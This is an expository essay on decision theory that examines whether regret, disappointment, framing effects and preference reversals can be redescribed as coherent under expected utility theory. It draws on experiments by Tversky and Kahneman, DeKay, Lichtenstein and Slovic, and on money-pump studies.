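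Loomes and Sugden did derive Allais's choices from regret theory, but Baccelli and Mongin point out that they assumed a separate draw for each option. Keep the same utilities, and let regret be the square of the difference in utility. With one ball, the score in choice 2 is 0.10 × 2² = 0.4 for the chance of 500 million and 0.01 × 10² = 1 for the chance of 100 million. With separate draws, she might win 500 million when the other option pays nothing, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.89. The scores become:

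- 10% chance of 500: (0.089 × 12²) + (0.011 × 2²) ≈ 12.9
- 11% chance of 100: 0.099 × 10² = 9.9

She now takes the chance of 500 million. In choice 1, separate draws make no difference because one option is certain, so she still takes the 100 million.

An observer can therefore test the redescription, though Baccelli and Mongin doubt that asking people or running experiments could establish whether people really count "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome. If someone makes Allais's choices even when she knows that one ball settles both options, regret about what the other option would have paid is not the reason.

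Disappointment is a more promising explanation. A regretful person compares her prize with what the other option would have paid, while a disappointed person compares it with what her own option might have paid. In a simplified version of Bell's later theory, the value of winning x from a gamble with an average prize of E is u(x) − d(E − x), where d measures how much it hurts to fall below the average. The mixed gamble has an average prize of 139 million, so someone who chooses it and draws ball 11 gets u(0) − d(139). If she had chosen the 10% chance of 500 million, the average would have been only 50 million, and she would have gotten u(0) − d(50), which is less painful.

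Baccelli and Mongin seem wrong to claim that a very cautious person, who judges each option by its worst result, will then make Allais's choices. In choice 2, the worst result is u(0) − d(11) for the 11% chance of 100 million and u(0) − d(50) for the 10% chance of 500 million. The second is worse, so the cautious person takes the 11% chance, and her choices satisfy expected utility theory.

Their conclusion can still be right if she averages over the possible results. Suppose utility is the prize in millions divided by 10, and disappointment is the square root of the shortfall in millions.

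| Option | Average utility of the prize | Average disappointment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Mixed gamble | 13.9 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| 11% chance of 100 | 1.1 | 3.0 | −1.9 |
| 10% chance of 500 | 5.0 | 6.4 | −1.4 |

She takes the certain 100 million and then the 10% chance of 500 million. If outcomes are sums of money, these choices break the sure-thing principle. When balls 12–100 pay nothing instead of 100 million, she expects less, and that changes how bad it is to draw ball 11.

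Baccelli and Mongin conclude that redescription fails here, because regret theory keeps the principle but doesn't account for the choices, while disappointment theory accounts for the choices but doesn't keep the principle. They think this failure is worse than the one with the polite guest, whose choices at least satisfied the contraction property vacuously. Their comparison seems too harsh. If "100 million, having expected 139 million" is a different outcome from "100 million, having expected 100 million", the options in choice 1 no longer share a result on balls 12–100. The principle then doesn't apply, so it holds vacuously, as the contraction property did.

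### Where the feelings belong

Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, make a further objection that depends on splitting each draw into two stages. In both choices, the risky option now begins with an 11% chance of a ticket, which has a 10/11 chance of paying 500 million and a 1/11 chance of paying nothing. Without the ticket, the chooser gets 100 million in choice 1 and nothing in choice 2. The overall odds are unchanged.

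Suppose she gets the ticket and it pays nothing. Mongin and Baccelli argue that she should be equally disappointed in both choices, because either way she has just missed 500 million, and what she might have won without the ticket no longer matters. If so, we have no reason to add regret or disappointment to the outcome in choice 1 only. A defender of the redescription can reply that what might have happened may still matter to her. In choice 1 she gave up a certain 100 million for the gamble, and she can blame herself for that at either stage. But then she may value a two-stage gamble differently from a one-stage gamble with the same odds, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory treats the two as the same lottery.

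They also think that feelings belong in how a person evaluates outcomes, not in the outcomes themselves, and that a theory of regret with a utility function over items like "nothing, with regret" would be "utterly unpractical". Schwarz grants that they may be right about convenience, but says he would try to keep the expected utility rule and restrict the utility function instead. This is easy to do with regret theory for choices between two options. Let the utility of "x, having forgone y" be ½ψ(x, y). The expected utility of X is then half the sum in Loomes and Sugden's formula, and the expected utility of Y is the negative of that, so she takes X exactly when regret theory implies she will. Bell's formula is already a utility function over prizes and expectations.

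On Schwarz's view of outcomes, Allais's original table doesn't describe the choices faced by someone who cares about regret. Broome's principle also allows the outcomes to be redescribed to include regret, provided that it is rational to prefer winning nothing without regret to winning nothing with it. Mongin and Baccelli read the philosopher Richard Bradley as broadly accepting this response to Allais in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), although he doesn't think that rationality requires everyone to maximise expected utility.

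Pettigrew's defence is more ambitious, because it covers people who are simply cautious and don't report any regret or disappointment. Buchak uses a character called Rhoda, who starts with the utility of an option's worst prize and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the utilities of nothing, 100 million and 500 million are 0, 10 and 20. Rhoda then values the options as follows:

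- 100 for certain: 10
- Mixed gamble: (0.99² × 10) + (0.10² × 10) ≈ 9.90
- 11% chance of 100: 0.11² × 10 ≈ 0.12
- 10% chance of 500: 0.10² × 20 = 0.20

So Rhoda makes Allais's choices. Pettigrew thinks that only expected utility maximisers are rational, partly because they estimate more accurately what options are worth. Suppose one bet is worth 100 on heads and nothing on tails, and another is worth 100 on tails and nothing on heads. An expected utility maximiser values each at 50, and Rhoda values each at 25. However the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the expected utility maximiser and 6,250 for Rhoda. Buchak replies that this doesn't show that Rhoda will choose an option that does worse than another however the coin lands. Pettigrew still doesn't conclude that Rhoda is irrational, because he thinks she can be redescribed as an expected utility maximiser.

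His method treats the same prize as a different outcome when it comes from a different option. It then sets each outcome's utility by dividing its contribution to Rhoda's valuation of the option by its probability. In the mixed gamble, 100 million contributes (0.99² − 0.10²) × 10 ≈ 9.70 and has a probability of 0.89, so its new utility is about 10.9. The 500 million contributes 0.20 and has a probability of 0.10, so its new utility is 2. The gamble's expected utility is 9.90, the same as Rhoda's original valuation, and her choices now maximise expected utility. But winning 100 million from the gamble now has a much higher utility than winning 500 million from it.

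Buchak allows that an odd ranking might be tolerable by itself, since a redescribed prize includes its probability and its place in the gamble, and so may not rank where it would if Rhoda could have it for certain. She thinks the order is unstable because Pettigrew has merged two attitudes, how much Rhoda wants each prize and how much weight she gives to the worse results, into a number that doesn't measure either. The disappointed person's utilities don't have this problem, because she can say whether winning nothing would bother her more after expecting 139 million than after expecting 50 million, and her answer doesn't depend on where anyone sets the zero on the utility scale.

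## The disease problem and choices that change with wording

Maurice changes his mind about staying home when the alternative changes, and how much a disappointed gambler values a prize depends on how much the gambler expected. In a framing effect, only the wording changes. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) give the best-known example in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read descriptions in terms of people saved, while another read them in terms of deaths.

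| Group | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 students | A: 200 people will be saved | B: 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 72% |
| 155 students | C: 400 people will die | D: 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people are saved, the other 400 die, so A and C have the same result. B and D also have the same result as each other. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university teachers and doctors.

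They explained it with prospect theory, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life gained or lost matters less than the one before. In a later version of the theory, described by Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, the value of an amount is typically that amount raised to the power 0.88. Saving 200 people is then worth 200^0.88 ≈ 106, and a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth only 600^0.88 ÷ 3 ≈ 93, so A looks better than B. Counted as losses, 400 deaths come to −195 and a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths to −186, so D looks better than C. (The theory also makes losses count about twice as much as gains, but that doubles both numbers.)

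The effect is one of the most reliable in psychology. Kühberger cites a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries in which it appeared, and an analysis of more than 40 experiments modelled on the disease problem, in which 63% took the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss. In the best recent replication, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (2026), DeKay analysed the choices of 1,697 American adults in four scenarios, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual wording, people took the risk in 23.8% of choices described as gains and 47.5% of choices described as losses.

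That gap of 24 percentage points is about half as large as the original, and most choices under each wording were for the certain option. But because DeKay assigned the wordings at random, the gap suggests that at least about a quarter of the choices would have been different under the other wording.

### Why wording is harder to redescribe

Suppose one person takes A over B and D over C. Since A and C describe the same outcome, and B and D the same gamble, she prefers "200 live" to the gamble and also the gamble to "200 live". This inconsistency is more basic than a cycle among three options, because she doesn't have a settled preference between even two. For this reason, Frisch, in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, considers framing effects more disturbing than other violations of utility theory.

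We can remove the conflict by splitting an outcome, as we did for Maurice:

200 live, worded as people saved > gamble > 200 live, worded as people dying

Maurice's two weeks at home differ because in one case he turned down a trip to the mountains. In the disease problem, the same people live and die under both wordings, the options are the same, and the chooser gives up the same alternative. Only the wording on the questionnaire differs, so for her choices to be coherent over richer outcomes, she has to care about the wording itself.

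She also has to care enough about the wording to accept more deaths for it. Suppose that, under the kinder wording, she would still choose the certain programme over the gamble if the programme saved only 190 people. By transitivity, she then prefers 190 survivors with the kinder wording to 200 with the harsher one. Few people would defend that preference, and Tversky and Kahneman think people generally want their preferences not to depend on the frame.

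Sometimes wording changes what the chooser experiences. Tversky and Kahneman mention that credit card companies wanted shops to call the difference between card and cash prices a "cash discount", not a "credit-card surcharge". A customer who resents surcharges feels worse when she pays one, and it seems fair to include her annoyance in the outcome. Someone choosing a disease programme may also feel worse about picking one described as leading to 400 deaths. But if that feeling decides her choice, she is putting her discomfort ahead of what she thinks is best for 600 other people.

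Presentation can also make people choose something that is worse by their own standards. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

The most popular pair, which 73% chose, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss. Adding up each pair gives:

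| Pair | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | win $240 | lose $760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | win $250 | lose $750 |

The less popular pair of gambles leaves people $10 better off whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the gambles already combined, all of them chose the better pair. In a version with much smaller stakes, where one participant in ten played for real money, 60% still chose the worse pair. To call these people coherent, we would have to suppose that they were willing to give up money to avoid adding the gambles together.

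### Hearing "at least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that the two wordings may not mean the same thing to readers. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. She might likewise take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die.

Suppose she guesses that a tenth of the people not mentioned will share the fate of those who are. She then expects A to save 200 + 40 = 240 people. Under C, she expects 400 + 20 = 420 to die, which leaves 180 alive. The gambles, B and D, each save 200 on average. If she wants to save as many people as possible, she should take A over B and D over C. The wording has changed her beliefs about the outcomes, but not her values.

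Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the usual wording, 58% of his participants chose to save 200 people for certain and 26% chose to let 400 die for certain. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but he had only about 38 people in each group, so the drop could easily be chance. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with the extra word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn uses "exactly" when he runs the experiment in his classes. Over two years, 63% of his students chose to save 200 for certain and 25% chose to let 400 die for certain.

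Chick, Reyna and Corbin trained people to fill in the missing half of each description, and a framing effect remained. DeKay concludes from this line of work that ambiguous wording may be enough to produce a framing effect but doesn't seem to be necessary.

DeKay also removed the ambiguity by stating what would happen to everyone. In one condition, the certain option was that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not be saved, and in another, that 200 people would not die and 400 would. (His scenarios had the same structure but different numbers.) Earlier researchers had mostly found that complete descriptions eliminated the framing effect, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants. DeKay had 477 in these two conditions, and they took the risk in 25.0% of choices about gains and 34.9% of choices about losses. Complete descriptions therefore reduced the gap from 24 points to 10.

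It's tempting to conclude that misreading causes the other 14 points. But a complete description also changes the emphasis, because "200 people will be saved" mentions only the good news. DeKay's other conditions give an idea of how much the choice of what to mention can matter. All of the people in this table read about lives being saved or not saved, and nobody read about deaths:

| Certain option | Risky option | Took the risk |
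|---|---|---|
| 200 saved | 2/3 chance that nobody is saved | 11% |
| 200 saved, 400 not saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 25% |
| 400 not saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved | 62% |

Emphasis probably explains more of the 14 points than misreading does, though misreading could also produce this pattern if people understood "400 not saved" as "at least 400". Mandel had found that people read "at least" into incomplete risky options less often than into incomplete certain ones, yet in DeKay's data the wording of the risky option had nearly twice as much influence as the wording of the certain one. The experiments with "exactly" removed the ambiguity but kept the one-sided emphasis, and the effect was still large in most of them.

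Missing information can't explain the last 10 points, because that gap remains even when the options are fully described. DeKay suggests that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and that "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die". This would make the certain option seem better when the wording is about saving and worse when it is about dying. A model based on this idea, which he hadn't planned to test, accounts for the remaining gap and also fits the data from an earlier experiment. If he is right, this part of the effect comes from how strongly people react to particular phrases.

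Tversky and Kahneman also posed a problem about money that leaves even less room for misreading. In a two-stage game, players had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage. Before the game began, they had to choose whether they would then receive a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and 74% chose the $30. Other people chose directly between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The overall odds were the same, but only 42% chose the $30. The players seem to have ignored the first stage and treated the $30 as certain.

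### What the choice of words tells a listener

A listener may learn something from which of two logically equivalent sentences a speaker chooses. Kühberger describes Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie's argument that people tend to mention a property when there is more of it than they expected. Someone who calls a glass half full suggests that she expected it to be emptier. "200 people will be saved" may likewise suggest that 200 is a good result, or that the speaker favours the programme. A listener who draws either conclusion is like Sen's visitor, who learned about her host from the menu. Her beliefs have changed, so we don't need to include the wording in the outcome.

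The idea that wording conveys information explains many everyday framing effects well. A shopper who sees mince labelled 80% lean may reasonably infer that 80% is high for mince. The idea fits the disease problem less well, because Tversky and Kahneman told readers to assume that the figures were exact scientific estimates. The wording should therefore not have affected how many people readers expected to live, although they might still have inferred a recommendation from it.

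The explanation can be tested by letting people know that a coin toss chose the wording. The wording then gives them no information, so the framing effect should disappear. Kühberger notes that descriptions are rarely chosen at random, and concludes that framing effects reveal the complexity of communication, not human irrationality. His conclusion seems too broad, because a listener can have good reasons to look for hints in ordinary conversation and still be wrong to find one in a particular questionnaire.

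Kühberger also describes a similar effect that involves no speaker. Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then let them choose between a certain four pellets and an equal chance of two or six. The birds' preferences shifted as people's do between gains and losses. This suggests that a reference point can change how much risk an animal takes even when the animal gets no hints about the options, though it isn't strictly a framing effect because the birds had different histories.

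### Macbeth's two descriptions of one killing

Mandel, Sher and McKenzie offer defences of people who think the two wordings tell them different things. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some people who know that they don't. In *Against extensionality* (Bermúdez, 2022), he argues that someone can rationally prefer A to B and B to C while knowing perfectly well that A and C are the same action. His example is Macbeth:

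bravely taking the throne > doing his feudal duty > murdering the king

Macbeth knows that he can take the throne only by murdering the king. Bermúdez thinks Macbeth can still favor the act when he sees it as taking the throne and oppose it when he sees it as murdering the king, because each description draws his attention to a real reason, his ambition in the first case and his loyalty in the second. In another of Bermúdez's examples, Agamemnon can see killing his daughter Iphigenia as obedience to the goddess Artemis or as murder.

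Kühberger doubts that this reasoning extends to cases where the descriptions are two ways of stating the same number. It is hard to defend preferring a project described as having a 70% chance of success to the same project described as having a 30% chance of failure. Bermúdez defends only some framing effects, and contrasts cases like Macbeth's with simpler ones in which a frame just primes people to seek or avoid risk. The disease problem looks like one of the simpler cases, because "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" draw attention to different people, but the reason for caring about both groups is the same.

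Macbeth's case can also be described differently. Killing the king would get him the throne, which he wants, but it would also be murder, which he wants to avoid. If we include both properties in the outcome, as Pettit's rule recommends, Macbeth is torn about a single option. Someone can be torn about an option without both preferring it to its alternative and preferring the alternative to it. Bermúdez needs Macbeth to have both preferences even after he has put the two descriptions together.

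If Macbeth does have both, someone could exploit him using only words. Suppose he has resolved to murder the king. He would pay a witch to release him so that he could do his duty instead, then pay her again for the chance to take the throne bravely. He would have paid twice and be back to his original plan. He might refuse the second offer because he can see that it involves the same murder, but then he seems to prefer duty to killing the king, all things considered.

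Bermúdez is right that considering an action under several descriptions can help someone notice reasons she had missed. Tversky and Kahneman also observe that people deliberately reframe choices to control themselves. A dieter might think of eating a slice of cake as breaking a promise. But she can do this to reach a settled preference about the cake, or to stick to one she already has.

### People who see both wordings

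Each student in Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment read only one version of the problem, so no student gave contradictory answers. DeKay's participants also saw only one type of wording, and he warns against assuming that differences between groups hold for individuals.

Frisch gave both versions to the same 31 students, mixed in with other questions. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the certain programme) to 10 (definitely the risky one). Their average answer was 4.4 when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 6.4 when they were described as deaths, and 65% answered the two versions differently. Some of these differences were probably noise, since 23% also gave different answers to two versions of a question about paying for petrol by cash or card, where the wording had no overall effect.

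Frisch then showed the students each pair of questions side by side and asked whether the two situations should be treated the same way. Only 10% said the two versions of the disease problem should be treated differently. But another pair asked how often they would play tennis with a painful elbow, either after paying $300 to join a club or without having paid. About three quarters would play more if they had paid, and a similar share thought the payment should make a difference. The two tennis situations differ in fact, and someone who hates wasting money can include the waste in the outcome. The sample is small, but these students seem to have been able to recognise a difference they cared about, and most didn't find one in the disease problem.

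This makes it hard to argue that they valued the wording itself, or that they knowingly held both preferences, as Bermúdez describes. It is less of a problem for Mandel. A student who first took "200" to mean "at least 200" might realise her mistake when she saw the versions together and agree that they should be treated the same. Someone who had unconsciously taken a hint from the wording might agree too.

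A larger experiment gives some evidence about what people do after noticing. In *Framing, Fast and Slow*, Lawson, Larrick and colleagues (2021) gave 1,846 people both versions of six kinds of framing problem over two sessions at least a day apart. People who saw both versions on the same page were more consistent than people who saw one version in each session. We would not expect this if they regarded the wordings as different outcomes.

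However, people who answered consistently hadn't necessarily discovered what they really preferred. In a separate study, Lawson and colleagues varied which version came first on the page. When the gains version came first, people were more likely to choose the certain option both times. They seem to have been influenced by the version they read first and then matched their second answer to their first. Everyone had the same two descriptions in front of them, so misreadings and hints don't easily explain this unless people settled on their first answer before reading the second description.

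Researchers have long expected participants who work out the purpose of the experiment to override their first answers in order to be coherent, an assumption that Aczel, Szollosi and Bago describe as common in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*. Experimenters therefore often separate the two versions with a delay or unrelated questions. This makes participants less likely to answer consistently just to look consistent, but also less likely to notice that the questions are equivalent.

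Lawson and colleagues also found that people who did better on tests of numeracy and reflection were more consistent, even when they saw the versions on different days. This would make sense if part of the framing effect comes from people failing to convert one description into the other. But Kühberger finds no consistent relationship between thinking style and framing across the literature, and only small effects of numeracy, so this result needs support from other experiments.

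### If every wording made a new outcome

Someone could still defend every framing effect by adding the wording to the description of each outcome. No answer to a reworded question could then conflict with an earlier one, just as no choices conflict when each option is labelled with its menu. Even a language model that gave a different answer to every rewording would count as coherent. Broome, quoted by Mamou, asked of redescription in general, "Where will it all end?" The worry is greater for wordings, because anyone can produce a new one by changing the language, the order of the options or a single adjective.

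If the wording were part of the outcome, we also couldn't apply a preference to a new description. Suppose a health minister prefers programme A to programme B. We couldn't infer which she would want if her adviser described the same programmes in terms of deaths. The adviser could choose the programme by choosing the words, and the minister would have no grounds for complaint, because she would have got what she preferred under the wording he used. To say that he manipulated her, we have to assume that both descriptions were about the same programmes.

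Tversky and Kahneman compare framing effects to looking at mountains. If one peak looks taller from the valley and another looks taller from the ridge, a hiker knows one of these impressions is wrong, even if she can't tell which. Treating the wording as part of the outcome is like deciding that each view shows different mountains. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because there is no objective measure of what someone should prefer, as there is of a mountain's height. They say it isn't obvious which of the two preferences a person should give up in the disease problem.

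They suggest it can help to ask which frame better predicts how the results will feel. A shopper could use this question to decide whether a surcharge is worth avoiding. It doesn't help with the disease problem, because each programme would affect the 600 people in the same way however it was described.

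## Preference reversals and experiments that take money from inconsistent choosers

People can also reverse a preference when the wording stays the same but the task changes from choosing between two options to putting a price on each. Take these two bets:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Otherwise | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 35/36 | $4 | lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 | $16 | lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

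Many people would rather play a safer bet than a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern psychologists call a preference reversal. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If each bet is exactly as good to her as its price, then by transitivity she should prefer the long shot.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported such reversals in 1971. They had noticed in an earlier experiment that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the odds, while their prices depended mostly on the prizes, so they designed pairs of bets in which the two would conflict. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, gives their results as shares of all the answers:

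| | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary money, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% | 54.4% |
| Imaginary money, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% | 60.2% |
| Real money, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% | 63.1% |

If these reversals were only random mistakes, we might expect about as many in each direction. Braga therefore regards the imbalance as the real challenge to economic theory, since people who are trying to get what they want can still make random mistakes. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

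The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to "discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they tested whether people gave inconsistent answers because they had too little reason to think carefully. They paid one group a flat $7. For each person in the other group, they picked one answer at random and carried it out for real money.

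The second group had a reason to state their true selling prices. Each person imagined owning a bet and named the lowest price she would accept for it, and the experimenter then made a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise she played the bet. If a bet was worth $4 to her but she asked for $6, an offer of $5 would leave her with a bet she would rather have sold.

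Playing for real money didn't make reversals less common. In the group paid a flat fee, 56% of choices of the safer bet conflicted with the prices people gave, compared with 70% in the group playing for money. Grether and Plott also wondered whether the word "sell" made people bargain, so in a second experiment they asked for the exact sum that would be as good as the bet. Reversals were about as common as before.

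Other sceptical economists had a little more success in reducing reversals. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel let participants earn more, and found that 45% of choices of the safer bet conflicted with the prices participants put on the bets, compared with 67% for the corresponding bets in Grether and Plott's experiment. Reilly told people the expected value of each bet, which made reversals less frequent, but they remained common.

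Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz later reanalysed the existing data in *Preference Reversals* and concluded that incentives matter more than most researchers had thought. When people had good reason to state their true prices, a model with stable preferences and random errors fitted the overall pattern as well as any model could. If that model is right, these people have a settled ranking of the bets and sometimes report it wrongly, so we don't need richer outcomes to explain their reversals.

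### A cycle or a wrong price

A preference reversal might come from a real cycle. The person who priced the long shot at $5 and the safer bet at $3.50 might prefer the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to a sure $3.80, and the $3.80 to the safer bet. Regret theory implies cycles in this direction. But her preferences might be transitive, and at least one of her prices wrong.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these possibilities by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sum of money fixed in advance. When the sum fell between someone's two prices, these extra choices identified the source of the reversal. With a sure $3.80, the possibilities are:

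| Long shot or $3.80? | Safer bet or $3.80? | Source of the reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $3.80 | a cycle | 10% |
| $3.80 | $3.80 | long shot priced too high | 66% |
| Long shot | Safer bet | safer bet priced too low | 6% |
| $3.80 | Safer bet | both prices wrong | 18% |

In 90% of the reversals, the choices were transitive. Most often, someone had put a high price on the long shot but chose a smaller sum over it. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) also conclude that reversals don't come mainly from cyclic choices, after allowing for people choosing differently from one occasion to the next.

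Theorists had also suggested that people with transitive preferences could show reversals if they violated the independence axiom. The random-offer method rewards honest prices only if people satisfy that axiom, so the prices these people name might conflict with their choices. Tversky and colleagues concluded that violations of independence couldn't adequately explain the reversals either.

Their own explanation is that people give the prize more weight when they answer in money. This might happen because, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested, someone pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and doesn't adjust far enough down for the odds. The safer bet needs only a small adjustment from $4, while the long shot needs a large one from $16, so she overprices the long shot by more. Collins and James (2015) found fewer reversals when people stated values as probabilities instead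 of sums of money, which fits this explanation.

The two options may also be close in value to the person choosing. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, reproduced the usual pattern and found that people took longer over choices that conflicted with their prices. People tend to choose slowly between options they like about equally, so a fairly small error in pricing may often be enough to reverse the order.

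To redescribe a wrong price as coherent, we would have to treat a bet as one outcome when someone chooses it and another when she prices it. Braga allows this if people care about the procedure itself. For example, an owner might hate to part with a chance at $16 and ask more for the long shot than she otherwise thinks it's worth. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people also reverse their preferences when they name buying prices for bets they don't own. It also wouldn't explain why they reverse less often when they state values as probabilities, unless they care about the units they answer in.

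### Trading against the inconsistency

A trader can take money from someone who makes these answers if she will buy and sell at the prices she names. Lichtenstein and Slovic published a transcript of an interview in which Lichtenstein tried this on a student. The bets were the pair described above, with points instead of money, at 100 points to the dollar. He had chosen the safer bet three times out of three. He had priced it at 400 points each time, and his latest price for the long shot was 550. She talked him through these trades:

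| Trade | Effect on his points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| He buys the long shot | −550 | −550 |
| He swaps it for the safer bet | 0 | −550 |
| He sells the safer bet | +401 | −149 |

The participant agreed to every trade, although he remarked after the second that he was losing money. When Lichtenstein pointed out that she was now 149 points ahead, he laughed and asked how many times they were going to do this.

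His explanations suggest that he set his prices by rough calculation. He said that 550 was about right for the long shot because he had about a one-third chance of winning, and a third of 1,600 is 533. But this ignores the 25/36 chance of losing 150 points, which brings the expected value down to about 385. He said he had priced the safer bet at 400 because he couldn't bid any higher. The bet can pay at most 400, so a buyer at that price could at best break even.

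After the trades, he agreed that his answers didn't fit together and said he might change something. But to stop the pump by changing only the price of the long shot, he would have had to lower it to 399 or less, and he said he would do that only to look rational. He still thought he would be happier playing the safer bet. He could see that he was losing points but couldn't say which of his answers was wrong.

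Other researchers built such trades into experiments. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, traded against people's inconsistent answers and, according to Tversky and colleagues, still observed reversals. In Chu and Chu's (1990) *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, explain that Chu and Chu put anyone whose choices and prices conflicted through a cycle of losing trades, then had them answer the same questions again. Participants also avoided being exploited when they moved on to new pairs of bets.

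In each cycle, the chooser loses the difference between her two prices. If she prices the long shot at $5 and the safer bet at $3.50, she buys the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safer bet, and sells that for $3.50, losing $1.50.

In decision theory's money pump, the agent is free to refuse every offer but accepts them all, whereas Chu and Chu's participants could avoid further losses only by changing their answers. A pump like theirs also exaggerates the inconsistency if it makes people buy at their selling prices. Loomes and colleagues found that, on average, people asked more for a bet than they would pay for it. A person who wouldn't sell the long shot for less than $5 might not pay more than $4 for it. She would then refuse the first trade, and making her buy at $5 would take a dollar that her answers didn't justify.

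### Markets without a pump

People seldom meet a trader who knows all their prices and choices. Loomes and colleagues point out that, outside the laboratory, open money pumps occur mainly in confidence tricks, and people probably protect themselves with simple rules such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door. They therefore tested whether ordinary market experience would also make people consistent.

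In one experiment, 175 students in groups of five or seven bought and sold bets in auctions. The safer bet gave an 81% chance of £4, and the long shot gave a 19% chance of £18. Each auction had six rounds, and after every round the students learned the market price and whether they had traded. At the end, they chose between the two bets.

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling: chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | 49 | 42 |
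| Selling: the opposite reversal | 10 | 19 |
| Buying: chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | 39 | 41 |
| Buying: the opposite reversal | 10 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose slightly in both kinds of auction. The imbalance shrank for selling prices but hardly changed for buying prices. The students did learn something, since the gap between their buying and selling prices narrowed.

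Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had found a much larger effect of experience. In their auctions, the usual imbalance appeared in the first round but had disappeared by the end of the fifth. However, participants may have been copying the market price. Suppose five people ask £3, £4, £6, £7 and £8 for a long shot, and the auction rule sets the price at the second-lowest figure, £4. If everyone then moves towards £4, most asking prices fall. Prices for safer bets have less room to move, so reversals become less common even if nobody has discovered what the long shot is worth to them.

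Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had found direct evidence of this kind of copying in an experiment published in 2003. In the later experiment they set the price at the middle figure, £6 in this example, so that copying would raise some prices and lower others. The later result is therefore better evidence of what happens when people trade repeatedly without a pump.

The students may not have wanted to keep their inconsistent prices. Suppose the long shot is worth £3 to a student but she asks for £5. If the market price is £4, she misses a sale that would have left her £1 better off, but she learns only that the price was £4 and that she still has her bet. If the price is £2 or £6, her mistake costs her nothing. A student in these auctions could therefore misprice a bet six times without seeing any loss, unlike Lichtenstein's student, who could watch his points disappear.

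### What it means to stop paying

We might use a money pump to test whether a redescription of the outcomes is right. Someone who stops paying as soon as she sees the loss presumably wasn't getting anything she valued in return. If she understands the trades and keeps paying, she may be buying something the trader hasn't noticed, like the traveller who paid to visit Paris and come home.

Stopping once isn't enough to show that the earlier choices were incoherent, because the traveller might also refuse a second trip to Paris the next day, having already seen the city. Chu and Chu's result is more informative because their participants also avoided the losses with new bets. If they had enjoyed something about the first round of trades, we might expect at least some of them to pay for it again when the bets changed.

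Continuing to pay is weaker evidence that a person values the trades. She may not have worked out why she is losing money, or may think the amounts too small to matter. The reversals that Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien still observed therefore don't show that their participants valued the trades. It would be more convincing if a participant could say what she was paying for and would pay a similar amount for it when an experimenter offered it separately.

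The people who stop reversing are also hard to interpret, because the pump changes the consequences of naming a price and so can change someone's answers without changing her preferences. Suppose she asks $5 for the long shot partly because she enjoys hoping for $16. After the pump, she may still enjoy hoping but decide it isn't worth losing $1.50 every time the trader returns. Or she may learn that this experimenter punishes high prices for long shots.

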